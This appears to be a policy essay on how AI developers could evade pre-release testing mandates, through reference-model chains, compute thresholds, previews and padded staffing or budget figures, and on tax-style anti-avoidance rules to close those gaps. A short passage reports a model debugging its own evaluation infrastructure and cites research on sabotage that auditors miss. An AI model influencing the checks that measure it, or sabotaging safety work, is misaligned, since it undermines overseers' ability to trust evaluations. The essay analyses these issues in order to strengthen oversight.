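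OpenAI made a similar argument about GPT-4.1 in spring 2025, before the Code existed. It said it would publish no safety report for the model because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It pointed out that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

If the stronger models are safe enough to sell, a weaker one from the same company probably adds little danger. But Appendix 2 would still require OpenAI to show that GPT-4.1 scored no higher on any of the relevant benchmarks, so showing this for "many" of them would not be enough. OpenAI would also have to compare safeguards, since a weaker model that refuses less can be more useful to an attacker. No law required a report on GPT-4.1, and OpenAI did not hide its decision.

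### How small differences add up

The Code doesn't set a numerical limit for a "minor" increase. Suppose a developer treats two percentage points as minor, and each new model becomes the reference for the next. Model A, which outsiders tested in full, scores 50% on a test of knowledge useful for making a biological weapon.

| Model | Score | Rise over its reference model | Rise over model A |
|---|---|---|---|
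| A | 50% | – | – |
| B | 52% | 2 points | 2 points |
| C | 54% | 2 points | 4 points |
| F | 60% | 2 points | 10 points |
| K | 70% | 2 points | 20 points |

Model K is the tenth successor to Model A. If the developer released a model every 73 days, the interval between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it would reach K in two years, and external evaluators would have tested none of its models since A.

A short benchmark might not detect these steps. On a test with 100 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about ten points in either direction. The Code calls for developers to allow a wide enough safety margin for such errors. That margin should count against the developer, so a noisier test should require the new model to score further below its reference model.

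The Code permits the chain only if B can serve as a reference model. Because B came out after July 2025, it must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process" to qualify. Its developer could argue that B completed every step that applied, since the rules for that process include the exemption from external evaluation. The AI Office could reply by citing the end of Appendix 2, which says that if a reference model loses its status, a developer that relied on it must find another within six months or complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the process. That wording implies that a model exempted from part of the process, as B was, hasn't completed all of it, so B can't be the reference for C. Although the Code doesn't expressly forbid a chain, the AI Office has the better argument, because signatories have also agreed to read the Code in light of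 its purpose.

Even if the AI Office allowed the chain, the developer would still have to assess K's own risks. Signatories must normally define measurable levels of dangerous ability in advance and decide what safeguards each level requires. If 70% crosses one of those levels, K's similarity to J does not exempt the developer from that level's safeguards.

The six-month grace period is a bigger problem in a chain, where B uses A as a reference and C uses B. If A turned out to be unsafe, B's developer would have six months to replace A as the reference or do the missing tests. If B failed those tests, the six months for C would start only then. The developer would still have to act on any risk it already knew to be unacceptable, but C's missing outside tests could be done a year late.

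American medical device law has produced chains of this kind. Under the 510(k) process, a manufacturer can sell many types of device once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds the new device "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The newly cleared device can then serve as the comparison for another. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg's *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013) traces the equivalence claims behind one hip implant, DePuy's ASR XL, through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA cleared the implant without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after too many patients had needed a second operation.

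The three researchers chose that implant because it had failed, so their study can't show how often such chains lead to failed devices. It does show that a regulator can approve each comparison and still allow a product that nobody has properly tested. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended replacing the 510(k) process, partly because equivalence to an older device doesn't establish that either device is safe and effective.

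FDA guidance does limit cumulative changes to a single product. A manufacturer that changes its own device should compare the result with the version the FDA last cleared, counting every change since then. A similar rule for AI would compare each model with the last one that outsiders tested in full. In the example, C would then be four points above A and exceed a two-point limit.

### Staying below a computing threshold

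Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A developer that keeps a capable model below that threshold may not have to test it, whatever it calls the model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to do this, looking at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the threshold of 10^26 in Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that President Trump has since revoked.

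| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further | Performance rises by about 2% once fine-tuning uses 14.4% of the original computing power |
| Model reuse | Uses an existing model to help train another, for example by distillation | Up to about 10 times less training |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | 20% to 76% less training |
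| More computing power in use | Lets the finished model work longer on each question | 100 to 1,000 times more power per question can replace about 100 times as much training |

Savings from expansion can bring a model just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. With a 76% saving, a model that would take 4 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch would take only 9.6 × 10^24. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for these savings when they calculate whether a model crosses the threshold.

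For fine-tuning, they recommend that the United States count the extra computing power once it exceeds 15% of the original amount. A developer could still train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tune it with another 14%, for a total of about 1.03 × 10^26. That total is over the American threshold, but the fine-tuning would not count. A second round of 14% would raise the total to about 1.15 × 10^26, so a regulator would also have to add the rounds together.

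Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these rough estimates come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. They also note that fine-tuning usually changes general ability very little, though it can have a large effect on narrow tasks. That exception matters for testing because many dangerous abilities are narrow. A few months of training on virology might barely change a model's average score but still make it far more useful to someone working with a virus.

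### Previews

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, labelling it first "experimental" and then a "preview". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. On 16 April, Google published a six-page model card, in which it said that a detailed technical report would come after the 2.5 series became "generally available". It published a longer report in late June, about three months after the public first had access to the model.

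A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* argued, however, that the commitments clearly covered the model, since Google had advertised it as "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks".

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made at the 2024 summit. They asked the company to define deployment as the point when the public gets access to a model. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind said it was fulfilling its commitments and its models go through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. But Google had told *Time* magazine that it gave the institute the model only after the March release. The institute therefore did no testing before deployment if deployment meant public access,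 though Google could say the institute had the model in time if it meant general availability.

The dispute was about voluntary promises to report, and a late report doesn't prove late testing. Google may have tested the model thoroughly before March. The timeline still shows how much a testing mandate would depend on how it defined "release". If the law required 20 business days of testing before general availability, a company could complete the whole period during a three-month public preview.

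A preview can also change while people are using it. In a post on Google's forum titled *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer complained that requests for the 25 March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro were returning answers from the 6 May version. An outside tester in the same position could have assessed the May version and reported the results under the March name.

Labels matter much less under European law. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if access is free. The Commission's examples include supplying a model through a programming interface, a web chatbot or a mobile app. A free public preview would almost certainly count as placing the model on the market.

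### Partners and internal use

A legislator could close the preview loophole by counting any outside access as release, but then sending the model to external evaluators would count as releasing it before they had tested it. The rule would also discourage developers from starting with a small group of vetted users and expanding gradually, which the Code lists as a safety measure, because they would have to finish all their testing before giving even that small group access.

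A rule that counted only public launches would let a company sell a model to large customers for months before any testing period had to end. The Commission treats copying a model onto one customer's own computers as placing it on the market. Executive Order 14409 also counts its 30 days back from release to trusted partners, not from the public launch.

Internal use is harder to define because no outsider receives anything. The Commission's guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. The AI Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In many cases, it is unclear which rule applies. For example, if an unreleased model writes much of the code for a company's public products, the company could call that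 research and development, while the AI Office could call it essential to the products.

### "Deploy" and "substantial modification" in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how American legislators define which model releases a rule covers, though it contains no testing period. As introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues, the bill would require a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a frontier model that is "new" or includes a "substantial modification". The report would cover the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside testers.

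The bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A public preview meets this definition whatever the company calls it. The bill excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model", so giving external evaluators access does not count as deployment. But a company could try to use this exclusion for a preview by saying that it released the model mainly to collect feedback. That argument would be weak for a product with millions of users but stronger for a trial with 50 corporate customers.

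Partner releases count as deployment unless that exclusion applies. If confidentiality obligations cover the release for security reasons, the developer can postpone publishing its report but must still send it to the Commerce Department official in charge by the time the partner gets the model. Purely internal use does not count as deployment. Large developers would instead send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, so an unreleased model could be in use for weeks before any official read about it.

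The bill is weakest on changes to a model. It defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing its parameters, and adding a feature. None clearly covers a developer that trains the same model for another month and offers it through the same app. The extra training could make the model much better at hacking without changing how anyone deploys it.

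A regulator could answer that the retrained model is "new", but the bill doesn't define that word. The regulator could also point to the definition of a frontier model, which counts the computing power used for the original training and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". That wording implies that further training is a kind of substantial modification, which conflicts with the bill's definition of the term. The frontier model definition does close part of the fine-tuning loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, because a developer could no longer leave its own later training out of the count. It is less clear whether the count for a small model distilled from a large one would have to include the large model's training.

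The problem extends beyond this bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft included a set of duties that were also triggered by a new model or a substantial modification. Those duties largely mirrored recent state laws.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification. It would also require each large developer to describe its process for deciding whether a change qualifies. If the criteria covered only changes in deployment, a developer could follow its published process and still release a much more capable checkpoint as the same model.

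## Meeting a staffing or budget floor without doing the testing

Even if a law defined "new model" and "release" so tightly that no developer could escape its 20-day testing period, a developer could comply by assigning just two people and a handful of chips to the testing. A legislator might therefore add a staffing or budget floor. Such a floor can count people, hours, qualifications, money or computing power, but a developer could meet any of these requirements with far less testing than the legislator would expect.

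| What the floor counts | How a developer could reach the number |
|---|---|
| People | List the same testers under several models, include managers, or hire after the tests end |
| Hours | Record waiting time and other work as testing |
| Qualifications | Put experts on the team list and leave the work to juniors |
| Money | Charge product work to the safety budget, or bill the tests a high price for the company's own chips |
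| Computing power | Grant it on paper, then deliver it late or at low priority |

Because no such floor is in force, most of the table describes conduct that a legislator can foresee but no one has documented. The main exception concerns computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fixed share of its computing power to safety research, and less than a year later people familiar with the work said that the team set up for that research had received far less.

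### Twenty names and eight testers

Suppose a law requires 20 full-time equivalents to test each new model. A full-time equivalent is one person's full working time, or the same amount made up from several people's part time. The developer sends the regulator a list of 20 employees:

| Who is on the list | Names | Full-time equivalents of testing |
|---|---|---|
| People who test full time | 4 | 4 |
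| People who spend half their time on other work | 8 | 4 |
| People who join after the tests have finished | 5 | 0 |
| People who only manage | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 8 |

The model gets 40% of the labour the law required, although everyone on the list exists and works for the company. A regulator who reads the law strictly can count each part-timer as half, because the law requires full-time equivalents, not a headcount. The late hires are harder to exclude, because they count if the regulator checks the number on release day or averages it over a year.

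It is even harder to decide whether managers should count towards a staffing floor. A manager who chooses the tests and challenges the results may contribute more than anyone who runs them, while one who only approves budgets and holidays contributes very little. Support staff raise the same difficulty, since an engineer can save a test by finding a software bug that made the model look weaker than it is. If the floor counted only the people who write and run tests, the developer would have a reason to spend less on engineers. Counting the whole department would include recruiters, who do no testing.

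The eight part-timers may well spend the other half of their week testing a different model. If the developer lists them in full for both models, eight people fill 16 places. A developer with three models in testing could submit the same 20 names three times, so 20 people would meet requirements that seem to add up to 60 full-time equivalents. Double counting could also happen across companies. If the law let developers count an outside evaluator's staff, two developers could unknowingly claim the same ten people in the same month.

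But banning shared staff would be a mistake, because testing software that a team builds once can serve all three models, and separate teams would each have to rebuild it. The developer could instead count each person's hours and divide them among the models.

### Hours in which nobody tests

Twenty people working eight hours a day for 20 business days work a total of 3,200 hours. A floor of 3,200 hours prevents a company from counting part-timers and late hires as if they had worked full-time for the whole period. But the regulator then depends on timesheets, and a company can record hours as testing work whether or not anyone tested anything.

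A developer can accumulate nominal testing hours without fraud. A tester who waits eight days for a login can honestly record 64 hours, because the company employed her to test and she was at her desk. A team can also record an afternoon it lost after reaching its rate limit for the model. A developer that wanted to reach 3,200 hours with little testing could assign people to long meetings, or to watching slow automated tests that don't need supervision.

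An hours floor also doesn't account for speed. If a team writes software that does a week of grading in an afternoon, the team still has to fill the hours it saved with other work, or at least record them as other work.

### AI agents as testing labour

AI agents now do much of the work that a staffing floor would count. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date, citing the model's scores on an automated behavioural audit.

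AI agents can be good at auditing. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that several frontier models matched or outscored human auditors who had AI help, though the models and the humans both missed most of the sabotage. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes a smaller trial with older models, which had to program four kinds of attack from written specifications and combine the results into a score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed the task in all 18 of their runs. GPT-4o completed it in 61% of its runs, and the paper describes it as too unreliable to use without human oversight or reruns.

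A staffing floor would be almost useless if agents' hours counted toward it. A developer could run 200 agents overnight for 16 hours and record 3,200 hours. The total would not show whether the work succeeded. GPT-4o failed in seven of its 18 runs, and the hours from those seven would count in full, as would the hours from any reruns.

Refusing to count AI agents toward a staffing floor can also penalize a developer that tests well with few people. One developer might have 20 people who write and grade tests by hand, while another has eight who direct agents through many times as many attacks. The second may well learn more about its model, but a floor of 20 people would require it to find 12 more. It would have to hire them from the same small pool of experts that government evaluators already struggle to hire from, or list people who do no real testing.

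Still, there is good reason to insist on people, because agents may share the faults of the model they test. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a commentary on the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, points out that Anthropic, short of time, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities", and its system card has a heading for "evaluation integrity under time pressure".

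*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a related criticism of a later model's assessment. The AI evaluators came largely from the same model family as the model they judged, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Two hundred copies of one model therefore provide much less scrutiny than 200 independent testers, because the copies will probably overlook the same problems.

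People have to spend time checking the auditing agents. The practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to know how reliable their agents were, whether the agents knew current attack techniques, and whether the agents' suggestions were becoming repetitive. The study recommends that auditors track agent versions and regularly evaluate the agents alongside the model under test.

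On balance, a staffing floor should count the people who design, check and interpret the agents' work, but not the agents themselves. The computing power the agents use could count toward a budget floor instead. A staffing floor of 20 would still penalise the developer with eight people, and the penalty will grow as agents take over more of the work, so any fixed headcount would need frequent revision.

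### Qualifications and the outside evaluator's assurance

The European Commission's Code of Practice requires testing teams to be competent but sets no minimum headcount. Each team as a whole must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and the Code lists a doctorate or three years in a relevant field as examples of suitable qualifications. Not every member needs both kinds of expertise, so a team of nine engineers and one virologist could qualify to test for biological risks, and that may be a sensible mix.

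The European Commission's text doesn't specify how much of the work the qualified members must do. A developer could put a qualified professor on the team, have her read the final report, and leave the tests to two recent graduates. The AI Office could object that a team doesn't combine its expertise if it never uses it, and the signatories' promise to read the Code according to its purpose would support that objection.

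Because the qualifications are only indicative, a developer can also justify hiring a skilled hacker with no degree. If a field is too new for anyone to have three years of experience in it, the Code allows study of that field or work in a related one instead. A binding list would be easier to check but might exclude some of the people who know the newest tests best.

Letting developers rely on an outside evaluator's own assurance about its staffing helps keep the test independent, since a developer that inspected the evaluator's staff lists and told it whom to assign would have too much influence. But the evaluator depends on the developer for access to the next model, so it has some reason not to admit that it is short-staffed. The Code doesn't prescribe what the assurance must contain, so an evaluator could draw up the list of 20 names above and call it adequate, and the developer could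 accept that in good faith.

However, the provision covers only staffing, so a developer can't use an evaluator's assurance to excuse too little time, access or computing power, which the developer itself must provide. Evaluators must also have significant expertise in the risk and experience in running evaluations.

There is a larger gap when no qualified evaluator comes forward. A developer may go ahead without an outside evaluation if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. But a developer could offer such low pay or such restrictive terms that nobody suitable applied, and this would be hard to distinguish from a real shortage of evaluators.

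### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The pledge was voluntary and concerned research, not testing before a release. But it specified an amount of computing power for safety, and the dispute that followed was about terms that a budget floor would also have to define.

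OpenAI disbanded the team, of about 25 people, in May 2024. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller allocation through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, senior managers routinely refused. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

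That is good evidence that the team was short of computing power, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the company left the terms so loose. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On that last reading, nobody could have called the promise broken before 2027.

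That summer, US senators asked OpenAI in the Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* to describe its steps toward the 20% or, failing that, to say what percentage it was actually dedicating to safety research. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the commitment in a post as covering "safety efforts across the entire company".

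The original announcement partly supports him. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so the computing power was never for the Superalignment team alone. But OpenAI said the purpose was to solve superintelligence alignment, and it described the new team's work as additional to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. If that existing work counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could meet a large part of the promise with work it would have done anyway.

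The words "secured to date" also limit the promise to a share of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it acquired later. If a company with 100 units promises 20 of them and then doubles its total supply every year, those 20 units are 2.5% of its 800 units after three years.

Late delivery also makes the same amount of computing power less useful. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how a developer might divide its chips between customers, capability research and safety research while AI rapidly surpasses human experts. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. Taking chips from customers for safety work at a constant rate lowers that to about 58%, and concentrating the safety work early lowers it to about 51%, with the same overall loss to customers. The percentages depend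 on assumptions about risk that nobody can check, but it is plausible that early work helps more, because its findings can be used against all later risks.

Teams testing a model before release have much less than four years to use their computing allocation. A team that receives its full allocation the week after launch can't use any of it for pre-launch testing. A low-priority allocation can cause a similar problem if the company's scheduling software interrupts tests whenever a product team needs the chips.

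### A third of which budget

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed a larger figure in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. This was an appeal, not a draft law, so they didn't need to define its terms. To enact it, a legislator would have to define which spending makes up the budget and which work counts as safety.

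Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing power, of which $1 billion goes to safety. It can change the safety share by choosing what to include in the total:

| Spending included in the total | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All computing power | $10 billion | 10% |
| Everything except serving customers | $6 billion | 17% |
| Research only, without the training of models for sale | $3 billion | 33% |

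With the narrowest total, the company reaches a third without spending another dollar on safety.

Real accounts leave room for such choices. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure combines research and model development with internal use and free users. A company in that position could argue that free users should be counted with paying customers, and that the final training of a product is manufacturing rather than research.

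The share can also change when nobody is trying to evade the rule. Estimates that Gan cites put research and development at about three-quarters of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. A third of research and development computing would have been 25% of all its computing spending in 2024 and 17% in 2025. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists deciding which activities to count as one of the main difficulties for any standard in this area.

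Defining safety is no easier. The research that Bengio and colleagues want to fund includes testing for dangerous capabilities, making models more robust, explaining how they work, reducing bias and building defences against AI-enabled attacks. A company could spend its whole third on robustness and none of it on testing. That would meet the proposal's terms and also improve the company's products, since customers want reliable models. A legislator who wanted more testing would need to set a separate floor for it.

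A company could go further and relabel ordinary product work as safety work. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a group that forecasts AI development, predicts that most research will mix safety and capability work. It also predicts that regulators will struggle to separate the two, because companies know far more about the research.

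How much testing a floor in dollars guarantees depends on prices. A developer that charges its testers $4 for an hour of chip time that costs it $1 could meet a $10 million floor with $2.5 million of real spending. Real costs can also use up a budget quickly. The head of EquiStamp, a company that builds evaluations, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, buying 10 to 20 flaws would use up $1 million and leave nothing for running the tests.

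The AI Futures Project suggests a way to avoid arguing over what counts as safety research. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capability research would bear the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capability research, and eventually rise to perhaps 25%. The group concedes that an overly strict publication rule could lead companies to keep their most advanced code out of the experiments, which would make the research less relevant.

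General safety research is better suited to publication than testing is. Publishing a full set of questions and answers about making a virus more dangerous would be hazardous, and even harmless test questions lose their value once developers can train the next model on them.

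## The case for numerical minimums with tighter definitions

Developers can't safely publish many of their tests, so outsiders can seldom judge for themselves how good the testing was. They can check dates, though, which is one reason to keep a minimum number of days even if a bare number is easy to evade. Legislators and regulators in tax and banking have dealt with similar evasion for decades, often by keeping the number and changing what counts toward it. A provision like this, written to block one known way around a law, is called a targeted anti-avoidance rule, and several existing ones block loopholes much like those in a testing mandate.

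### Why set a number at all

A numerical minimum that binds every company is easy to check, and it also removes the reward for rushing, as Steven Adler wanted. If each week's lead over a rival is worth $50 million, a company that tests for one week while its rival tests for four gains $150 million, but it gains nothing when both must test for four weeks. A duty to allow "adequate" time removes that reward less reliably, because each company has to guess how little time its rival will get away with.

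A numerical minimum with loopholes can leave a careful company worse off than no rule would. If a hasty company can meet a four-week minimum by submitting an early checkpoint for testing while it continues to train, it loses no time, but a company that takes the rule seriously waits four weeks. Careful companies therefore have a commercial reason to want tight definitions.

Testing teams would benefit too. A manager who wants to launch on Thursday can overrule a colleague who thinks another week of testing would help, unless a statute requires that week.

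### Stopping the clock on shareholders who take no risk

US tax law has had a minimum holding period for shareholders since 1958, and people have disputed which days count for just as long. An American company that receives a dividend from another American company can usually deduct half of it from its taxable income, or 65% if it owns at least a fifth of the payer. Without a minimum holding period, a company entitled to the 50% deduction could buy a share for $100 just before a $5 dividend, collect the dividend, and sell the share for $95 after the price fell by the same amount. It would break even before tax, but it would pay tax on only $2.50 of the dividend and have a $5 loss to set against other gains.

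In 1958, Congress first required companies to hold such shares for more than 15 days. A company can hold shares that long while avoiding nearly all the risk of owning them, for example by buying an option to sell them at a fixed price. The rule therefore excluded days on which the company had such an option, a contract to sell, or an open short sale (a sale of borrowed shares that earns the seller a profit if the price falls). According to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Rules applying to deductions for dividends received*, Congress raised the minimum to 45 days in 1984 and widened the exclusion.

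Section 246(c)(4) of the *Internal Revenue Code* now also excludes from the holding period any days when the holder has "diminished his risk of loss" through positions in "substantially similar or related property". If a company holds a share for 60 days but is protected against a price fall for 20 of them, only 40 days count, and it loses the deduction.

A developer that gives testers a login but not a usable model has also met the formal requirement while avoiding the burden. The matching AI clause would not count any day when evaluators lacked full access to the final model, which could include days when they had only an early checkpoint, were waiting for documents, or had too little computing power.

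Stopping the clock is proportionate, since a one-day outage delays the developer by one day and doesn't restart the period. It also means nobody has to prove a motive. If security checks delay a login by eight days, those eight days don't count, whether the developer was being careful or slow.

### Adding up split contracts and small changes

Many tax treaties let a country tax a foreign builder's profits only if the building site lasts more than 12 months. HMRC, the UK tax authority, treats a site as a single unit even if several customers ordered the work, such as for a row of houses. Building a road also counts as one project, even though the contractor's crews move along the route.

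Corporate groups got around this by splitting construction contracts between related companies so that no single company reached 12 months, as Deloitte's *Global oil & gas tax newsletter* explains. One subsidiary could work on an 18-month project for nine months, and its sister company could finish it in another nine.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drafts a widely used model tax treaty. According to EY (2015), its *Preventing the Artificial Avoidance of Permanent Establishment Status, Action 7* offered countries two remedies for the practice: a test of the arrangement's principal purpose, or a rule that automatically adds the related companies' time together.

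Article 14 of the OECD's multilateral tax convention automatically adds together the time that related companies spend at a site. If a company has worked at a site for more than 30 days in total, tax officials add the time that closely related companies spent there on connected activities in other periods of more than 30 days each. Companies are closely related if one controls the other, the same owners control both, or one owns more than half of the other. The two subsidiaries' nine months each then add up to 18, and the country can tax the profits.

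If updates are added together automatically, officials don't have to argue about why a developer split them. In Canadian government procurement, contract splitting is "an intent question", according to a speaker in proceedings published by openparliament.ca, and a buyer can split a contract if it has a justifiable reason. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that released five small updates could nearly always give a justifiable reason for releasing them separately.

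The matching AI clause would therefore add up all changes since outsiders last tested the model in full, much as FDA guidance does for medical devices. The developer's reasons for separating the changes would not matter.

The law would need to specify which changes to group together. Article 14 doesn't define "connected activities". The UN's model treaty uses a similar phrase, "the same or a connected project", and a UN (2014) paper noted that the official commentary gave no guidance on it and that countries might interpret it differently. For AI, a workable definition would cover every change to one model's parameters, safeguards, tools or system prompt.

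### Counting each tester once

Companies used to book large profits in low-tax islands where they had an address but no staff. Under pressure from the European Union, Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, the Cayman Islands and others introduced economic-substance laws in 2019. A company in a business that these laws cover, such as banking or fund management, must carry out its main income-earning activities on the island and have adequate staff, spending and premises there. The Cayman law also requires the staff to have appropriate qualifications.

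The laws let a company meet the requirement through a local service firm. Without a further restriction, a firm with ten employees and 40 clients could let every client claim all ten, which would make 400 employees on paper. Joint guidance from Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man forbids this double counting. If the ten employees divide their time equally among the clients, each client can claim a quarter of one employee. Under the guidance, companies should also report precisely what resources their service providers used, with evidence such as timesheets.

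An AI staffing floor could use the same method. Each hour of a tester's work would count toward only one model and one developer, so a developer that listed the same 20 full-time testers for three models would have an average of fewer than seven per model.

These laws show how to count staff toward a minimum, but they are less helpful for setting that minimum, because they require "adequate" staff, and the number that is adequate depends on the facts of each business.

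### Daily averages in place of a snapshot

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, greatly improved a figure that investors saw only once a quarter. Banks often raise cash through a repo, in which they sell bonds and agree to buy them back a few days later. Accountants normally treat this as a loan, so the bonds stay on the bank's books. In deals it called Repo 105, Lehman handed over bonds worth at least $105 for every $100 of cash and used the extra to justify booking the deals as sales. It used the cash to pay off debts just before the quarter ended, then borrowed again afterward to buy the bonds back.

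Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that these deals had removed about $50 billion from Lehman's balance sheet at the end of May 2008. Lehman reported net assets of 12.1 times its tangible equity, which is roughly the shareholders' money available to absorb losses. Without the deals, the ratio would have been 13.9.

A daily average would have made the deals nearly pointless. If they lasted ten days in a 91-day quarter, they would have reduced average assets by about $5.5 billion, and the ratio would have been about 13.7.

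US regulators now require the largest banks to use daily averages of their balance-sheet assets when calculating their leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposure. Many banks elsewhere continued to report quarter-end figures for a long time. Benjamin Munyan's *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Market* (2015) found that non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one large US repo market at the end of each quarter. Some banks evidently arrange their business around the reporting date when a rule measures only that day.

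A developer could do the same with a staffing floor that officials check on release day. It could have eight full-time testers for 19 days, bring in 12 more on day 20, and report a staff of 20. The daily average is much lower:

(19 × 8 + 1 × 20) ÷ 20 = 8.6 testers

The AI clause would apply the minimum to this average and measure computing power the same way. An average can hide gaps, since 40 testers for ten days and none for the other ten also average 20, so a day on which nobody tests should not count toward the testing period.

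### Combining affiliates and repeated training

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, already contains two rules of this type. One counts later training toward the computing threshold. The other includes a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under common control, when measuring its size.

A "large" developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. If one subsidiary spends $700 million on training and another spends $600 million on fine-tuning and evaluation, the group's total is $1.3 billion. The bill requires this measurement on the first day of every month, so a company can't avoid the definition by moving its spending from December to January.

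The affiliate definition also has a gap. It covers a company that controls another "through an intermediary" but doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, it would include a company that owns a developer through a holding company but not one that owns the developer outright. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since the *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the size tiers as "measured with affiliates". Adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would solve the problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill, so the July wording may not last.

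The matching clause in a testing mandate would treat companies under common control as one developer, so a group could not avoid a testing period by having one subsidiary train a model and another fine-tune and sell it.

### A model clause for a 20-day period

A legislator could combine these rules in a short provision. The figures other than the 20 days are illustrative.

1. A developer may release a frontier model only after external evaluators have had 20 qualifying days with the release version, meaning the parameters, safeguards and system prompt that the developer has declared final.
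2. A business day qualifies only if evaluators tested the model that day and had the release version, its documentation and at least 90% of the computing power in their test plan.
3. If the developer changes the release version, earlier days still qualify only if the evaluators confirm that all the changes since then, taken together, have not increased the risks they measured.
4. At least ten full-time equivalents must test the model, on average, over the qualifying days. Each hour of work counts for only one model and one developer.
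5. Companies under common control count as one developer, and so do contractors that train the model on its behalf. All their training of the model counts toward any computing threshold.
6. A developer may immediately release a change that only restricts a model already on sale, if it notifies the regulator within 24 hours and gives evaluators the changed version for five business days.

In the earlier 20-day example, testers had an early checkpoint for 18 days and the finished model for two, with half the computing power they needed. Assuming that the developer met the staffing floor, the count would be:

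| Business days | What the testers have | Days under a bare 20-day rule | Qualifying days under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 18 | Early checkpoint and its successors | 18 | 0 |
| 19 and 20 | Finished model, half the computing power | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 0 |

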